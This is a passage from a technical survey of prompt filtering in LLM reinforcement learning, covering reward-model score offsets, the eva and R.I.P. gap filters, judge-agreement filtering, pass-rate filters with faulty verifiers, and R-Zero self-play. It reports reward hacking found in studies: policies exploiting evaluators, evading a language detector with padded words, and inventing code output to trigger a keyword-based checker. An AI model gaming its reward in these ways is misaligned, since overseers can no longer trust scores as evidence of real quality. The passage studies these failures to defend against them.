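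*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, reports that when the model was trained on prompts from a dataset called HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The paper concludes that the reward model could not score these prompts reliably, and the final model was trained on a different collection. A filter that treats low reward as a sign of useful difficulty could easily have kept the HelpSteer3 prompts.

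### The case for avoiding high scores

Even so, there is a good argument for Pre-PPO. If the policy can easily exploit the evaluator on certain prompts, training on those prompts teaches the policy to do so, and dropping them takes much less work than building a better evaluator.

The training curves support this. With the 25-billion-parameter model, Pre-PPO performed about as well as the baseline for 2,000 steps. The baseline then levelled off, while Pre-PPO kept improving until step 4,000. How long test scores kept rising also depended on the type of evaluator. On tasks with a verifier, they rose throughout training. On tasks where a generative reward model had a reference solution, they rose until about step 2,800, but only until about step 2,100 if a reward model had picked the reference.

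Shen and colleagues also put the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back, and performance improved slightly. On those tasks the evaluator has a solution to check against, so a high score is more likely to mean a correct answer. The benefit of Pre-PPO therefore seems to come from tasks such as creative writing and role-play, where high scores were least trustworthy. This is a reason to apply the rule only to tasks where someone has inspected the high scores and found hacking.

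The experiments leave some doubt about how much the selection itself contributed. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%, so the gain does not come from quantity alone. But the main comparison is with the original million prompts. A random tenth of the new prompts would have been a more direct control.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, found that a reward model for code, where tests reveal whether an answer is correct, was more reliable at high and low scores than at moderate ones. They grouped answers with similar rewards and measured how well reward predicted correctness, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear fit. Keeping only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt raised $R^2$ from 0.886 to 0.952, whereas keeping only the highest-scoring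 lowered it to 0.454. This method filters answers and keeps every prompt, so it does not contradict Pre-PPO. Still, high scores are not always the unreliable ones, so developers should use labels from another source to find where their evaluator errs before they choose which end of the scale to cut.

### Comparing scores between prompts

Sorting a pool of prompts by score requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which ordinary reward-model training does not ensure. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on $R(a) - R(b)$ for two answers to the same prompt. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves these differences unchanged, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers to the same prompt identically and still select different prompts.

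*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers. The share was about zero for the human ratings of the same answers.

They then tested selection on an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, using 378 prompts with four answers each. For each model, they kept the 30% of all the answers that it scored highest. The selected answers had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings. The scores are therefore useful across prompts, but selecting by them falls well short of the best possible selection.

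Almost all of the shortfall came from comparisons between prompts. A better choice of how many answers to keep from each prompt would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points, without changing any model's ranking within a prompt. Perfect rankings within prompts would have added about another 0.05.

The obvious fix of subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from a separate set of answers, made the selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and for two Claude models acting as judges. Subtracting the average removes real differences in quality along with the arbitrary offset.

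Training a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters to match each prompt's average human rating raised the rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points over the same training without that target. But the model was slightly worse at ranking answers within a prompt, with an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 76.1% without the target. Standard benchmarks for reward models test only rankings within prompts, so they are a poor guide to which model should filter a dataset.

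Fixed cutoffs are also risky. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising scores within each domain and taking the lowest tenth. Their reward model also compares each answer with a reference for the same prompt, which gives the score a baseline. But the references vary in quality, so the same answer will score higher against a weak reference than against a strong one.

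It is less clear how much these errors affect a trained policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the selection of good answers, not of low-scoring prompts. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned models on data filtered with either raw or mean-subtracted scores and detected no difference in the results.

### Reward gaps: eva and R.I.P.

The difference between two scores for the same prompt does not depend on $c(x)$, so a rule based on score gaps avoids the offset problem. Two influential studies used such gaps and drew opposite conclusions.

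Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, introduced a method called eva. It starts from the idea of *regret*, the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn and the reward that the current one earns. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so eva uses the best of several sampled answers instead. The *informativeness* of a prompt is

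$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i)$$

When the policy generates new answers throughout training, eva subtracts the average reward instead of the minimum. It samples prompts in proportion to their informativeness, and a language model rewrites them to be more complex or varied. The policy then trains on the results, and the cycle can repeat.

Ye and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, with 10,000 initial prompts and a reward model called ArmoRM. They measured the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a round of eva raised the win rate from 51.6% to 60.1%. With RLOO, an algorithm that samples new answers as it trains, the rate was 62.4% with eva and 52.6% without it. They also varied how the DPO version chose its prompts:

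| Prompts preferred | Rewritten? | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Yes | 60.1% |
| High average reward | Yes | 58.5% |
| No preference | Yes | 57.5% |
| Low average reward | Yes | 56.7% |
| Large gap | No | 55.3% |
| High variance in reward | Yes | 54.8% |
| Small gap | Yes | 52.3% |

Rewriting prompts without any preference accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained. Favouring low average rewards did slightly worse than no preference, so the advantage of low scores in Pre-PPO may not extend to other pools. Variance and gap are closely related measures of spread, yet their results differ by more than five points, so it is hard to conclude much from the smaller differences in the table.

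A large gap can also come from the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers and the evaluator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. The average gap is about $2.85\sigma$, although there is nothing to learn. Eva will draw prompts three times as often if the evaluator is three times as noisy on them. One answer that exploits the evaluator can also produce a large gap. But if the evaluator makes the same mistake on every answer, the gap is zero and eva never selects the prompt. Ye and colleagues assume that the reward comes from an oracle, and they warn that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or hallucinations.

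Research on games and simulated environments, where regret-based selection originated, has since found similar problems. *No Regrets* (2024) reports that common estimates of regret do not predict which tasks an agent can solve sometimes but not always. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can stall once training cannot reduce any of the regret left in the selected tasks. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) lists randomness and hidden information as causes of such regret. It describes an alternative score, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$, and many pass-rate filters are based on the same idea. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), common regret estimates favour tasks that the agent already solves. For language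 models, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts prompts to the current policy and looks for variation in rubric scores between rollouts.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, kept the prompts with small gaps. They reasoned that an unclear prompt leads to answers that vary widely, including some very poor ones. They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt stayed if it met three conditions:

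- the reward of its worst answer was above the median for the pool;
- the length of its worst answer was above the median;
- the gap between its best and worst answers was below the median.

Only 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts passed the filter. DPO on these scored 43.1 on Arena-Hard, against 37.9 for DPO on all 20,000. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of general instruction following, the win rate was 57.8% against 48.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the filter raised the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. The filter also worked when people supplied the ratings, so the gains are unlikely to be only a quirk of one reward model.

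The 70B model scored 76.7 when trained on prompts selected using the 8B model's answers, well below the 82.9 it scored when the prompts were selected using its own answers. Shen and colleagues reused a selection in the same way, so they may have missed part of the possible gain.

Both eva and R.I.P. used ArmoRM, so the reward model does not explain why eva favours prompts with large reward gaps and R.I.P. favours those with small ones. The difference may come from their prompt pools. WildChat contains fragments and nonsense, and two language models rated 22.9% of its prompts as low quality. The R.I.P. filter reduced that share to 8.9%. A large gap may often indicate a bad prompt in such a pool, but may more often indicate room for improvement in a cleaner one. The gap condition also removed coding and other technical questions that Yu and colleagues concede are not necessarily low quality.

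More troublingly, the filter cut the share of unsafe prompts from 12.27% to 0%. Yu and colleagues had asked two strong models to answer each prompt three times and marked it as unsafe if any reply declined for safety reasons. Refusals are short and receive low rewards, so these prompts fail the filter's conditions on the worst answer. Yu and colleagues count their removal as an advantage, but without them the policy gets no practice in deciding when to refuse, just as it got none in recognising unsolvable math problems. They left safety evaluations to future work.

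R.I.P. also differs from Pre-PPO in the errors it fails to remove. By favouring small gaps between scores, it removes many prompts with noisy scores but keeps those on which every answer scores well. It will therefore keep a prompt on which the policy has learned to exploit the evaluator consistently.

Some developers still select for small reward gaps and others for large ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains on user conversations, uses the three R.I.P. conditions with fixed thresholds, including a maximum gap of 1. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), on models that translate another model's internal states into text, requires pairs with a gap of more than 0.2 and drops inputs that have none. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* also filters out the most ambiguous comparisons.

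### Agreement between judges

Using several judges can remove some errors that are undetectable from a single judge's scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Two language-model judges rated each answer against a rubric. If their ratings differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, the algorithm replaced that answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so the answer had no effect on the update.

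The drop-on-disagreement method removes individual answers rather than whole prompts. But if a prompt has eight answers and the judges disagree about seven of them, the prompt contributes nothing, because all eight answers end up with the same reward. The filter can therefore change the prompt distribution too.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers the two models disagreed on most raised it to 0.347. When the judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, with more weight given to the more confident judge, the same filter raised the score from 0.330 to 0.364. Using only the best single judge gave 0.339. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the filter dropped about 24% of answers, and its advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

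The results depend heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the score was 0.314 without the filter, 0.273 when the filter dropped 2% of the answers, 0.330 when it dropped 5%, and 0.301 when it dropped 9%. It is hard to see why a slightly weaker filter would do so much worse, so some of the difference probably comes from variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also chose the medical threshold using these questions, which are part of the benchmark they use for the final scores.

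They warn that the filter may remove answers where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses. They also point out that using several judges does not remove shared biases.

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently, on 95% of the answers. On the other 5%, they share a blind spot and are always wrong. Each judge then errs on 14.5% of all answers, and about a third of those errors come from the blind spot. If the developer keeps only the answers on which the judges agree, the error rate falls to 7.2%, but the blind spot now accounts for 84% of the errors. The two olympiad proofs that both the verifier and the jury overrated would probably have passed such a filter.

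## Pass-rate filters and verifiers that reject right answers

A pass-rate filter keeps or drops a prompt based on how many of its rollouts the evaluator accepts, regardless of how good the answers are. Developers use these filters mostly in mathematics and programming, where a rule or a set of tests determines what passes. A rule-based checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one written in an unexpected form. If it rejects every right answer to a prompt, the filter drops the prompt as too hard.

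### Why developers drop uniform groups

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, and that penalty still changes the policy, as Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*

For a prompt with pass rate $p$, the chance that $G$ rollouts include both an acceptance and a rejection is

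$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, this chance is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, 57% at 0.1 and 8% at 0.01.

As training continues, the policy solves more prompts on every attempt, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update and the updates become noisier. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source reinforcement learning system, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*. It draws more prompts than the batch needs, discards those whose rollouts all passed or all failed, and continues until the batch is full. Despite the extra sampling, the policy reached the same performance faster.

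With two rollouts, the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance is largest at $p = 0.5$, so many developers prefer prompts that the policy solves about half the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the variance approximates how much the policy can learn from a prompt (its *learnability*). In experiments with 3B and 7B models, a filter based on this idea outperformed plain GRPO with fewer than half as many updates.

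Developers choose different cutoffs. *Logics-STEM* (2026) ignores groups with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.95. When the researchers turned off both this filter and one for overlong answers, training collapsed early. *ReNCE* (2026) reports better results from training on prompts with a pass rate of at most 0.5 than from dropping only uniform groups. It also permanently removes a prompt once its pass rate exceeds 0.8.

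Permanently removing a prompt is riskier than dynamic sampling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that a uniform group shows only that one sample of answers contained no contrast, not that the prompt is unimportant. Dynamic sampling can draw the same prompt again later, when the policy may do better, but a filter that runs once before training excludes it from the whole run.

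### What evaluator errors do to the pass rate

The earlier formula for the expected pass rate can be rearranged to separate the evaluator's errors from the policy's ability. If $c$ is the true pass rate and $\tilde{p}$ the observed one,

$$\tilde{p} = \rho^+ + J c, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Youden's index, $J$, is the share of right answers the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In an audit, anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $c$, but a pass-rate filter uses $\tilde{p}$ without correcting for these errors.

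The table shows three prompts where this goes badly wrong. The last two columns give the chance that a group of eight rollouts has mixed rewards, assuming errors are independent across rollouts.

| Prompt | True pass rate | Evaluator's error | Observed pass rate | Mixed group with a correct evaluator | Mixed group with this evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 0.3 | Rejects 80% of right answers | 0.06 | 94% | 39% |
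| Impossible | 0 | Accepts 50% of wrong answers | 0.5 | 0% | 99% |
| Already mastered | 1 | Rejects 50% of right answers | 0.5 | 0% | 99% |

On the moderately hard prompt, the evaluator rejects all eight rollouts 61% of the time, compared with 6% for a correct evaluator. The filter then drops the prompt as too hard. When the prompt passes the filter, about a quarter of its rejected answers are right, and the update makes the model less likely to produce them.

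An impossible prompt, such as a self-contradictory problem, has the highest possible observed variance when the judge accepts half of the invented solutions, so a pass-rate filter would favour it. If the judge accepts solutions at random, the prompt adds only noise to training. If the judge favours a confident tone, the policy learns to sound confident. On a prompt the policy has mastered, all the answers are right, so differences in reward come only from the judge's mistakes and every penalty falls on a right answer.

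Dynamic sampling also changes the size of the penalties. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on hard prompts it greatly amplifies the average penalty for rejected answers but barely changes the average reward for accepted ones. A rejected answer has a non-zero advantage only if at least one of the other $G-1$ rollouts passes. Leaving out the uniform groups therefore multiplies its average penalty by

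$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-\tilde{p})^{G-1}}$$

For groups of eight, this factor is 1.09 at a pass rate of 0.3 and 2.8 at 0.06. So the false negatives on the moderately hard prompt remove most of its groups and raise the average penalty in the rest, including the penalty for right answers.

More rollouts reduce sampling error but do not reduce the evaluator's error. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how well difficulty labels reproduce when the same model answers the same problems again. They used a half-billion-parameter model and 1,023 problems from MATH, and called a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. To measure agreement between two rounds of evaluation, they divided the number of problems marked hard in both rounds by the number marked hard in at least one. They predict a ratio of 63% with eight rollouts per problem and 73% with sixteen.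 A ratio of 90% would need about 242.

They also examined 218 prompts that an earlier study's rule excluded because at least one training run had produced no reward on them. The model solved 116 of these at least once in 128 later attempts. A larger sample can correct this kind of mistake, but on the moderately hard prompt in the table it would only confirm that the observed pass rate is 0.06.

### How often right answers fail

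Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false negatives directly in *TinyV*. They had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared those answers with the reference solutions, and both marked 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, as correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one.

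The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not a false-negative rate, so it also depends on how often the policy is right. The most common causes of these mistakes were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval written in place of an inequality.

The same team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts each. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35%. So about three in ten of the prompts that dynamic sampling would have dropped as too hard had a right answer among their rollouts.

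That proportion is probably higher than in an ordinary pool, because Xu and colleagues picked problems with low observed pass rates, measured partly by Prime Verifier itself. Selecting problems that appear difficult also selects for mistaken rejections, as the covariance identity predicts.

How often a checker rejects right answers depends heavily on how the answers are written. In an earlier audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical ways. One checker rejected 35.1% of the rewritten answers with square roots, while another rejected 0.2%. One checker rejected 50.0% of answers in which only the whitespace had changed. The rewrites were artificial, so these figures do not measure error rates on a policy's own answers.

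How often verifiers reject right answers also depends on the subject. Gupta and Joshi cite Huang and colleagues, who found that rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers on average in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

Language-model judges without an answer key reject right answers more often on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted problems into four groups by how often a range of models solved them, then examined GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 right answers from each group. GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often work out their own solution and compare the answer with it, and that solution is more often wrong on hard problems. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems.

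Judges also accept more wrong answers as the model they grade gets stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. If a judge accepts 83% of wrong answers to a problem the policy never solves, at least seven of eight rollouts will pass about 59% of the time, and a pass-rate cutoff of 0.8 will then remove the problem as mastered. Zhou and colleagues measured the 32% and 83% rates on existing answers, not during reinforcement learning.

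A verifier's errors on rollouts of the same prompt also tend to occur together, since the answers often share a form. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 from 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that correlation, eight verdicts provide about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for those with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt, which Xin did not separate out, and the estimate does not use human labels to identify the errors.

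The filter loses more prompts when the checker's errors are correlated within each prompt. Suppose many prompts have a true pass rate of 0.3, and the checker rejects every right answer on 80% of them and none on the rest. The average false-negative rate is still 80%, but the average chance that all eight rollouts fail rises from 61% with independent errors to 81%. More sampling can't recover the prompts on which the checker rejects every right answer.

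### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's errors are *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. *Systematic* errors also depend on some other feature of the answer or prompt, such as a format or a keyword, so the policy may be able to learn them.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. An answer with true reward $r^*$ receives $\rho^+ + J r^*$ on average. Subtracting the group's mean removes $\rho^+$ and leaves the difference between right and wrong answers at $J$ times its normal size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the update again, but its direction stays the same as long as $J$ is positive.

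In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues predict from this that the policy learns at a rate proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and collapses when $J$ is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper's experiments on code support this prediction, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. If the training budget is fixed, slower learning can also lower the final score.

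In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic verifier errors. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and built specific errors into the checker. With correct rewards, the accuracy of both models rose from near 20% to about 90%.

Systematic false negatives behaved much like random errors. When the checker rejected right answers that used a certain formatting symbol, the policy stopped using the symbol and then learned almost normally. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

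Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the correct sum, nearly every rollout passed by about step 50, which left little contrast between rollouts, and accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy also plateaued, at 64.3%, when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". With "python" as the keyword, accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy began to write code and invent the code's output.

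To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated how answers with a given trigger score under the correct checker relative to the other answers in their group. Frequent triggers associated with worse answers led to collapse, while those associated with better answers usually led to a plateau. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. For example, accepting near misses on only one side of the correct sum gave worse results than accepting them on both sides, although it produced fewer false positives at the start.

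Adding a correct checker on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second step.

Some systematic false positives are harmless because the policy cannot learn to trigger them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that programming tests that accept some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. In another study they review, a policy trained against a language-model judge found an exploitable error and collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

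### How many wrong rewards training can tolerate

Several studies have found that training still works when many rewards are wrong. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models to write code and reversed the test results for whole groups of rollouts. With up to 15% of groups reversed, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of that of a run with no reversals.

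Both results have limits. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was 0.4. They also used PPO, which does not compare rollouts within a group as GRPO does. Plesner and colleagues found that errors on individual rollouts were more harmful than errors on whole groups. Reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

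Uniform groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, may explain part of this. Reversing every reward in such a group leaves the rewards identical, so the group still has no effect. If each rollout has a separate 10% chance of reversal, a group of eight correct programs gets mixed rewards 57% of the time, and the reversals account for all the differences between them. Dynamic sampling would keep those groups because their rewards are mixed.

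Realistic errors can also be more harmful than random ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's wrong answers, which they rechecked to confirm were wrong. Gupta and Joshi put the average drop in score across five mathematics benchmarks at 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. The rechecking was important because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and earlier claims that training tolerates entirely wrong labels had relied on data with this flaw.

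### When the same verifier also filters

These studies measure the effect of wrong rewards on prompts that the researchers chose in advance. Their results may not hold if the same verifier also decides which prompts stay in the training set, even if its errors are random.

Suppose the policy solves every prompt in a pool 90% of the time, and the evaluator reverses all the rewards on a random 40% of prompts. The observed pass rate is 0.9 on the normal prompts and 0.1 on the reversed ones. Dynamic sampling keeps both kinds equally often, because its formula treats pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 the same, so reversed prompts remain 40% of the batch. But a filter that keeps only groups with between one and four acceptances out of eight removes nearly all the normal prompts, and about 99% of the groups it keeps have reversed rewards. Even a policy that can tolerate 40% reversed rewards would then be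 training almost entirely on reversed ones.

Systematic false negatives can also become permanent. In the experiment with English answers, the policy recovered because it kept receiving problems until it found a form that the checker accepted. A filter that ran once before training would have removed most of those problems, since almost no answer passed at first. Dynamic sampling, by contrast, might have sped up the recovery by filling batches with the rare groups that contained an accepted answer. Egashira and colleagues describe no pass-rate filter of either kind in their experiments.

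The moderately hard prompt from the table shows the same difference on a smaller scale. If the policy's true pass rate later rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance that the verifier rejects all eight rollouts drops from 61% to 25%. Dynamic sampling will then use the prompt more often, but if a filter removed the prompt before training, it stays excluded.

Larger groups would also help. With 32 rollouts instead of eight, the chance of a uniform group at the original pass rate is only 14%. Xiong and colleagues criticise DAPO for using the same group size on every prompt, which pushes training towards problems of medium difficulty. They give harder prompts more rollouts. But if the evaluator rejects every right answer to a prompt, no number of rollouts is enough, and such prompts could take up much of the extra computation.

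The closest experiments so far change either the filter or the verifier. Chakma and colleagues compared two similar rules for removing prompts, one of which discarded about 5% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. Over five runs each, the resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy on held-out problems. The experiment could not reliably detect effects that small, but it is some evidence that large changes in a filtered set need not matter much, at least when the verifier stays the same, as it did here.

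Xu and colleagues changed the verifier instead. They trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems known to produce false negatives, using TinyV raised its average score across four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% and added about 6% overhead to training. The gain was largest on a benchmark of answers that are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary pool of problems, since the researchers chose ones on which Prime Verifier was known to fail.

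They also trained the model on 5,000 problems from another dataset, whose answers are easy to check. It scored 53.0% on the hard-to-check benchmark, lower than when it was trained on the original problems with Prime Verifier's flawed rewards. This suggests that leaving out prompts because they are hard to verify can hurt performance more than training on them with some wrong rewards. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and half of the benchmark comes from the same collection as the original problems.

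A direct test would train the same policy with and without a pass-rate filter, using both an accurate and a flawed verifier, and measure accuracy on the kinds of prompt whose correct answers the flawed verifier rejects. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to recheck the rejected answers before dropping a prompt on which every rollout failed. The second checker needs a low false-positive rate, or it will let impossible prompts back in with pass rates that look ideal. Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false-positive rate.

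## Models that write their own training problems

The filters described so far choose from an existing pool. When a model writes the problems itself, there is no fixed pool to compare the training set with, and the problems it writes depend on how it is rewarded. In some systems the model also supplies the answers, so both a problem and its label can be wrong without any outside information to correct them.

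### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematics that several later systems build on. It starts with two copies of a base model, one of which becomes the proposer, called the Challenger, and the other the solver.

The proposer trains first, with GRPO, while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new problem ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and $p$ is the share of the ten answers that match it. The proposer earns

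$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

This is 1 if half of the answers agree and 0 if all of them do. The aim is to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where its rewards vary most.

A proposer could collect this reward by writing one good problem repeatedly, so R-Zero subtracts a repetition penalty. It uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to group similar problems within a batch. Each problem's penalty is its group's share of the batch, so if a quarter of the batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25.

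After five updates, the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a problem enters the training set only if between three and seven answers match the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on these problems for 15 GRPO updates, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. Then the next round begins.

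The quantity $p$ plays the part of a pass rate, but it measures only whether the solver agrees with itself.

### Four problems in the loop

Suppose the proposer writes four problems. One is ambiguous: "How many squares are there on a chessboard?" The solver answers 64 five times, counting only the small squares, and 204 five times, counting squares of every size. The other three problems are clear, but the solver makes the same mistake on all of them, at a different rate on each.

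| Problem | The solver's ten answers | Proposer's reward before the repetition penalty | In the training set? | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5 for one reading, 5 for the other | 1.0 | Yes | Arbitrary |
| Usually wrong | 6 wrong, 4 right | 0.8 | Yes | Wrong |
| Nearly mastered | 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.2 | No | Right |
| Confidently wrong | 9 wrong, 1 right | 0.2 | No | Wrong |

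The ambiguous problem earns the highest possible reward, so the proposer learns to write more like it. The solver learns to prefer whichever reading happened to become the label.

Training reinforces the error on the problem that the solver usually gets wrong. R-Zero uses five rollouts per problem at this stage. If three of them repeat the wrong answer, each of those has an advantage of +0.82, and each of the two right answers has −1.22. As the updates accumulate, the share of wrong answers may rise from six in ten to nine in ten. The problem then looks like one the solver has nearly mastered, so the filter drops it. The reward also gives the proposer little incentive to write similar problems, since they now earn 0.2 instead of 0.8. After that, the error can change only as a side effect of training on other problems.

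Huang and colleagues argue that low agreement often indicates an unclear problem or an unreliable label, so the filter's lower cutoff should improve the data. The upper cutoff makes the labels less accurate if the solver is right more often than not, because it removes the most lopsided votes, which are then more likely to be right. If the solver gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the majority is right in 73% of all votes, with ties broken at random, and in 69% of the votes that pass the filter. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority is usually wrong with or without the filter.

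### Gains and decline

R-Zero initially raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks, from 42.58 to 49.07 over three rounds. Problems from an untrained proposer already raised the average to about 45, so training the proposer accounts for roughly 4 of the 6.49 points gained.

The pseudo-labels got worse in the meantime. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 problems after each round and compared the pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed were correct. The two matched on 79% of problems in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems had become harder. The first-round solver matched GPT-4o on 59% of the first set but only 47% of the third.

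These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which probably also makes more mistakes on harder problems. An ill-posed problem has no right answer, and if both models make the same mistake, the label counts as correct. A second check, which used Gemini to grade a different sample, gave accuracies of 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% in the same three rounds, then 42.2% in the fourth. Both checks show a steep decline, but their third-round figures differ by 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain.

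Training can still help with labels this poor because the majority answer is right more often than a single answer. On the third set of problems, the pseudo-labels matched GPT-4o's answers 63% of the time, while no checkpoint of the solver matched them more than 50.5% of the time.

The improvement did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, one with 1.7 billion after two, and one with 4 billion after three. In the fourth round, the 4-billion model's score fell from 49.07 to 46.52, which was still above its starting point. Wrong labels alone do not explain the timing. The smallest model began to decline when its labels were 70.6% accurate, judged against Gemini's answers, while the largest was still improving with labels that were 48.8% accurate. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies a model's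 existing biases.

Their ablations support the concern about diversity. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average to 45.76, and removing the filter lowered it to 47.35. The filter mattered more for general reasoning, where the average fell from 31.15 to 26.69 without it, so using the filter was better than not using it, despite its effect on confident errors.

Results were worse when one set of weights was used for both roles. The shared model peaked at 47.31 after one round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, close to the base model. Its label accuracy was down to 32.6% in the third round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

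### When a program supplies the answers

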